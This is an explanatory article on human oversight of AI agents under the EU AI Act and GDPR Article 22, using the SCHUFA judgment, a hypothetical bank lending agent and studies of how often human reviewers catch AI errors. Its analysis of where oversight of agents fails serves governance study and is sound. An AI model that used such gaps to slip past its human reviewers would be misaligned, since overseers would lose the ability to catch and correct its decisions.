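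Article 14 doesn't require the overseer to examine every output. It lists what the overseer must be able to do, and the provider has to enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Article 14's duty on automation bias is particularly modest because it covers only awareness of the bias, and people can reject a bias in principle and still show it, as in Baron and Hershey's experiment on outcome bias.

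The Act is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Suppose one reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. Adding a second who is equally good and judges independently would reduce that to 9%, but adding one who simply follows the first would leave it at 30%. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum work, where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

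### December 2027 at the earliest

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the eight sensitive areas and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products.

A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Developers often replace the language model inside an agent, and it is debatable whether this counts as a significant change.

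The same regulation relaxed a duty that already applied to all AI systems. Companies must still support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that anyone reaches a particular level.

People have disputed whether the Act fits agents at all. Its definition of an AI system refers to "outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", and the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky warned that this may not capture the actions agents take on their own (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). The European Commission says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the existing definitions are sufficient and that the same duties apply to an agent as to any other system in its class. However, the Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

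### A credit score that was already the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

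*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), made it much harder to argue that a decision is not "solely" automated because an employee signs it. The case is better known as SCHUFA, after a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but called the weighting of the individual factors a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint. She went to court in Wiesbaden,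 and the judges asked the CJEU whether the score itself could be an automated decision.

The CJEU checked three conditions. First, there must be a decision, a term the CJEU held broad enough to include calculating a score. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, as the score did. Third, it must affect the person significantly. The CJEU considered this condition met because the Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score leads the bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases".

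A score that plays a "determining role" in granting credit is itself the automated decision. The CJEU reasoned that any other reading would leave a gap in the law. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring because it did not make the decision, and the bank could not because it generally doesn't know how the score was produced.

The bank had formal authority over the loan, but the CJEU based its judgment on who had real authority. It didn't ask whether a bank employee had read OQ's application or signed the refusal. A signature therefore doesn't protect a company whose staff almost always follow the score, though the judgment sets no percentage threshold. The CJEU also left open whether SCHUFA had acted unlawfully, which depended on whether German law provided a valid exception. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it did.

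### When the agent changes its method halfway

Suppose a bank has an agent that collects applicants' documents, estimates what they can afford to repay and recommends whether to lend. A loan officer signs the final decision. One applicant's payslips won't open, so the agent estimates her income from deposits into her current account. It misses the part of her salary that goes into a savings account and recommends refusal. The officer sees "income too low" and signs the refusal.

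Which moment counts as the decision depends on what the agent and the officer do.

| What happens | Probable decision under Article 22 | How firm this is |
|---|---|---|
| The agent closes the application over the missing payslips and nobody checks | Closing the application | Firm, since the GDPR's preamble gives automatic refusal of online credit as an example |
| The agent recommends refusal, and officers follow almost all such recommendations | The recommendation | An interpretation that extends SCHUFA from a score to an agent |
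| The officer reads the documents and makes up her own mind | The officer's refusal | Follows from the word "solely", but it is unclear how much review is enough |
| The agent switches from payslips to deposits and carries on | None yet, because the switch neither grants nor refuses the loan | An interpretation |

The bank would be unwise to rely on the argument that SCHUFA doesn't apply to the recommendation because that case involved two companies. The CJEU was worried that neither company would explain the score, whereas here the bank runs the agent itself and can examine its records. But the argument about a determining role doesn't depend on how many companies are involved.

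The table also shows how an adaptive agent can create an automated decision that nobody planned. The bank designed a process in which an officer always signs. If the agent reacts to an unreadable file by closing the application, the applicant gets a refusal that no officer has seen. The bank could prevent this by giving the agent no means of closing an application.

Under the AI Act, the deployer assigns the overseer, who need not be the person who set the agent's goal or the one who signs. The overseer must be a human being, so a second model that checks the agent's actions, like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, can be among the safeguards but can't fill this role. The applicant isn't an overseer either, and her rights under the GDPR are separate. In the Lisbon trip, one traveller set the goal, supervised the work and bore the consequences, but here the officer can make a mistake that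 affects only the applicant.

The officer's involvement doesn't exempt the bank from the high-risk rules. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems on 19 May 2026, which *AI Act Update* (Vogel, 2026) describes as not strictly binding but likely to influence regulators. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains that under the draft, human involvement doesn't change a system's classification, which depends on its intended purpose. Splitting the work among several agents wouldn't exempt the bank either, because the draft assesses complex and agentic systems as a whole, according to Arthur Cox, another law firm.

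### Could reviewing only the result be enough?

Parts of Article 14 fit result review well. An overseer must be able to disregard or reverse an output, and can do so after the agent has finished. The Act doesn't specify how often a person must look, so a bank might argue that its officers need to see only the recommendation, provided they can open the records or stop the agent.

This argument is weakest where the Act requires overseers to be able to monitor the system's operation and detect anomalies. The officer who sees "income too low" cannot tell that the payslips failed to open. If the bank showed her "income estimated from deposits because three payslips were unreadable", she could spot the problem while still reviewing only the result. A regulator might accept this, depending on how it interprets the Act, but a result without that information would be hard to defend.

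Article 14 also refers repeatedly to the system's "output", but an agent may do harm without producing any single output that an overseer would reject. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office shop. Claude found products that people wanted, but it lost money over the month. It repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. An overseer who saw only one discount might reasonably have let it pass. The researchers consider the Act's oversight rules ill-suited to agents, because the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries and a fairly stable level of risk once it is in use.

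Under Article 22, the timing of the review is crucial. An officer who seriously examines a recommendation before the refusal goes out may be making the decision herself. If she looks only after the applicant has received an automatic refusal, the decision was automated, and the bank needs one of the three exceptions. Her review can then serve as the human intervention the applicant may demand, but the original refusal still counts as automated.

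### Does the law ask for something people can't do?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argued that such rules rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they can't, the rules do harm, because they make a flawed algorithm look acceptable and let the agency that adopted it avoid responsibility.

Suppose a lending program wrongly refuses 50 people a year. The bank would find this hard to justify, so it has officers review every refusal. If they catch one mistake in five, ten people get their loans and 40 are still wrongly refused. An officer has now signed each of those 40 refusals, and the bank can blame that officer if the refusal leads to a complaint.

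The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers, even if the operator had little control over what happened. The remote worker who told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals could end up in this position.

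There is strong evidence that oversight often fails, including the low catch rates for permission prompts. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Performance fell on decision tasks but improved on creative ones. When the AI was better than the person, adding the person lowered performance.

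This comparison is strict, however. If an AI is right 90% of the time, a person 80% and the two together 86%, the pair counts as a failure even though the person does better with the AI than without it. Article 14 is also meant mainly to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, rather than to raise average accuracy. A stop button that someone uses once in ten years could be worth having without improving it.

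Green proposes replacing reliance on individual overseers with institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

That order makes sense for a benefits office choosing a system it will use for years. It is harder to apply to agents whose makers change them every few months. A private bank also has no obvious equivalent of a democratic vote, though the requirement for evidence would work there too.

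The AI Act avoids part of Green's criticism. Human oversight is one of several requirements for high-risk systems, and Article 14 aims it particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the others. A company therefore can't excuse an inaccurate system by having an attentive employee oversee it. Article 22 of the GDPR is more open to the criticism, because it doesn't apply when a human makes the decision.

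### When human review works, and when it is only for show

Some overseers do their job well. *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, cites a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2% of cases, and nearly nine in ten of those overrides were correct. The article reports that the AI alone would have missed hundreds of blood clots.

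These figures don't include the AI's errors that the radiologists accepted. The radiologists caught 85% of the AI's errors if they accepted 100, but only 36% if they accepted 1,000. The same article mentions a review in which wrong advice from a machine increased people's incorrect decisions by about a quarter.

As with Claude Code's prompts, a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that the reviewer approves without checking. A radiologist can check an AI's reading against the scan, but a loan officer who receives only a score has nothing to check it against. A court deciding whether the loan officer really makes the decision would learn more from the information she had than from her approval rate.

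Gaube and colleagues turn this into a set of conditions. To monitor a system, overseers must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an intervention that works in time must be available. The loan officer in the example fails the first condition because nobody shows her that the payslips were unreadable, a problem that a better screen might fix but more training would not.

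Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down everyone's role revealed that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. This is useful, but a plan that looks complete may still fail in practice, and the exercise did not measure whether overseers caught more errors. The researchers also accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible when several agents interact, and suggest restricting such systems before anyone uses them. They leave open what should happen when meaningful oversight isn't possible.

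Wilson and colleagues are closer to Green. They use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for the practice of mentioning a "human in the loop" to make a system look safe. They argue that the phrase blurs the difference between being kept informed, usually without having to act, and being part of a control loop, which exists to change what a machine does. A loan officer who receives a finished recommendation may be in the loop only in the first sense.

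They also worry that most AI systems involve some human role and therefore escape the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, leaving the people affected with little information. SCHUFA narrows this loophole considerably. People can also request their personal data regardless of how a company made its decision, but they may lose the right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, which OQ needed to understand her score.

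Wilson and colleagues recommend asking what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it. The AI Act provides no ready-made measure. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers understand a system's limits well enough.

A bank can test its own officers before an official standard exists. It could mix 50 wrong refusals of invented applicants into their normal work over several months. If the officers caught ten, their true catch rate would probably lie between 11% and 33%. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, but a bank with that result would struggle to argue that its officers, rather than the agent, decide who gets a loan.
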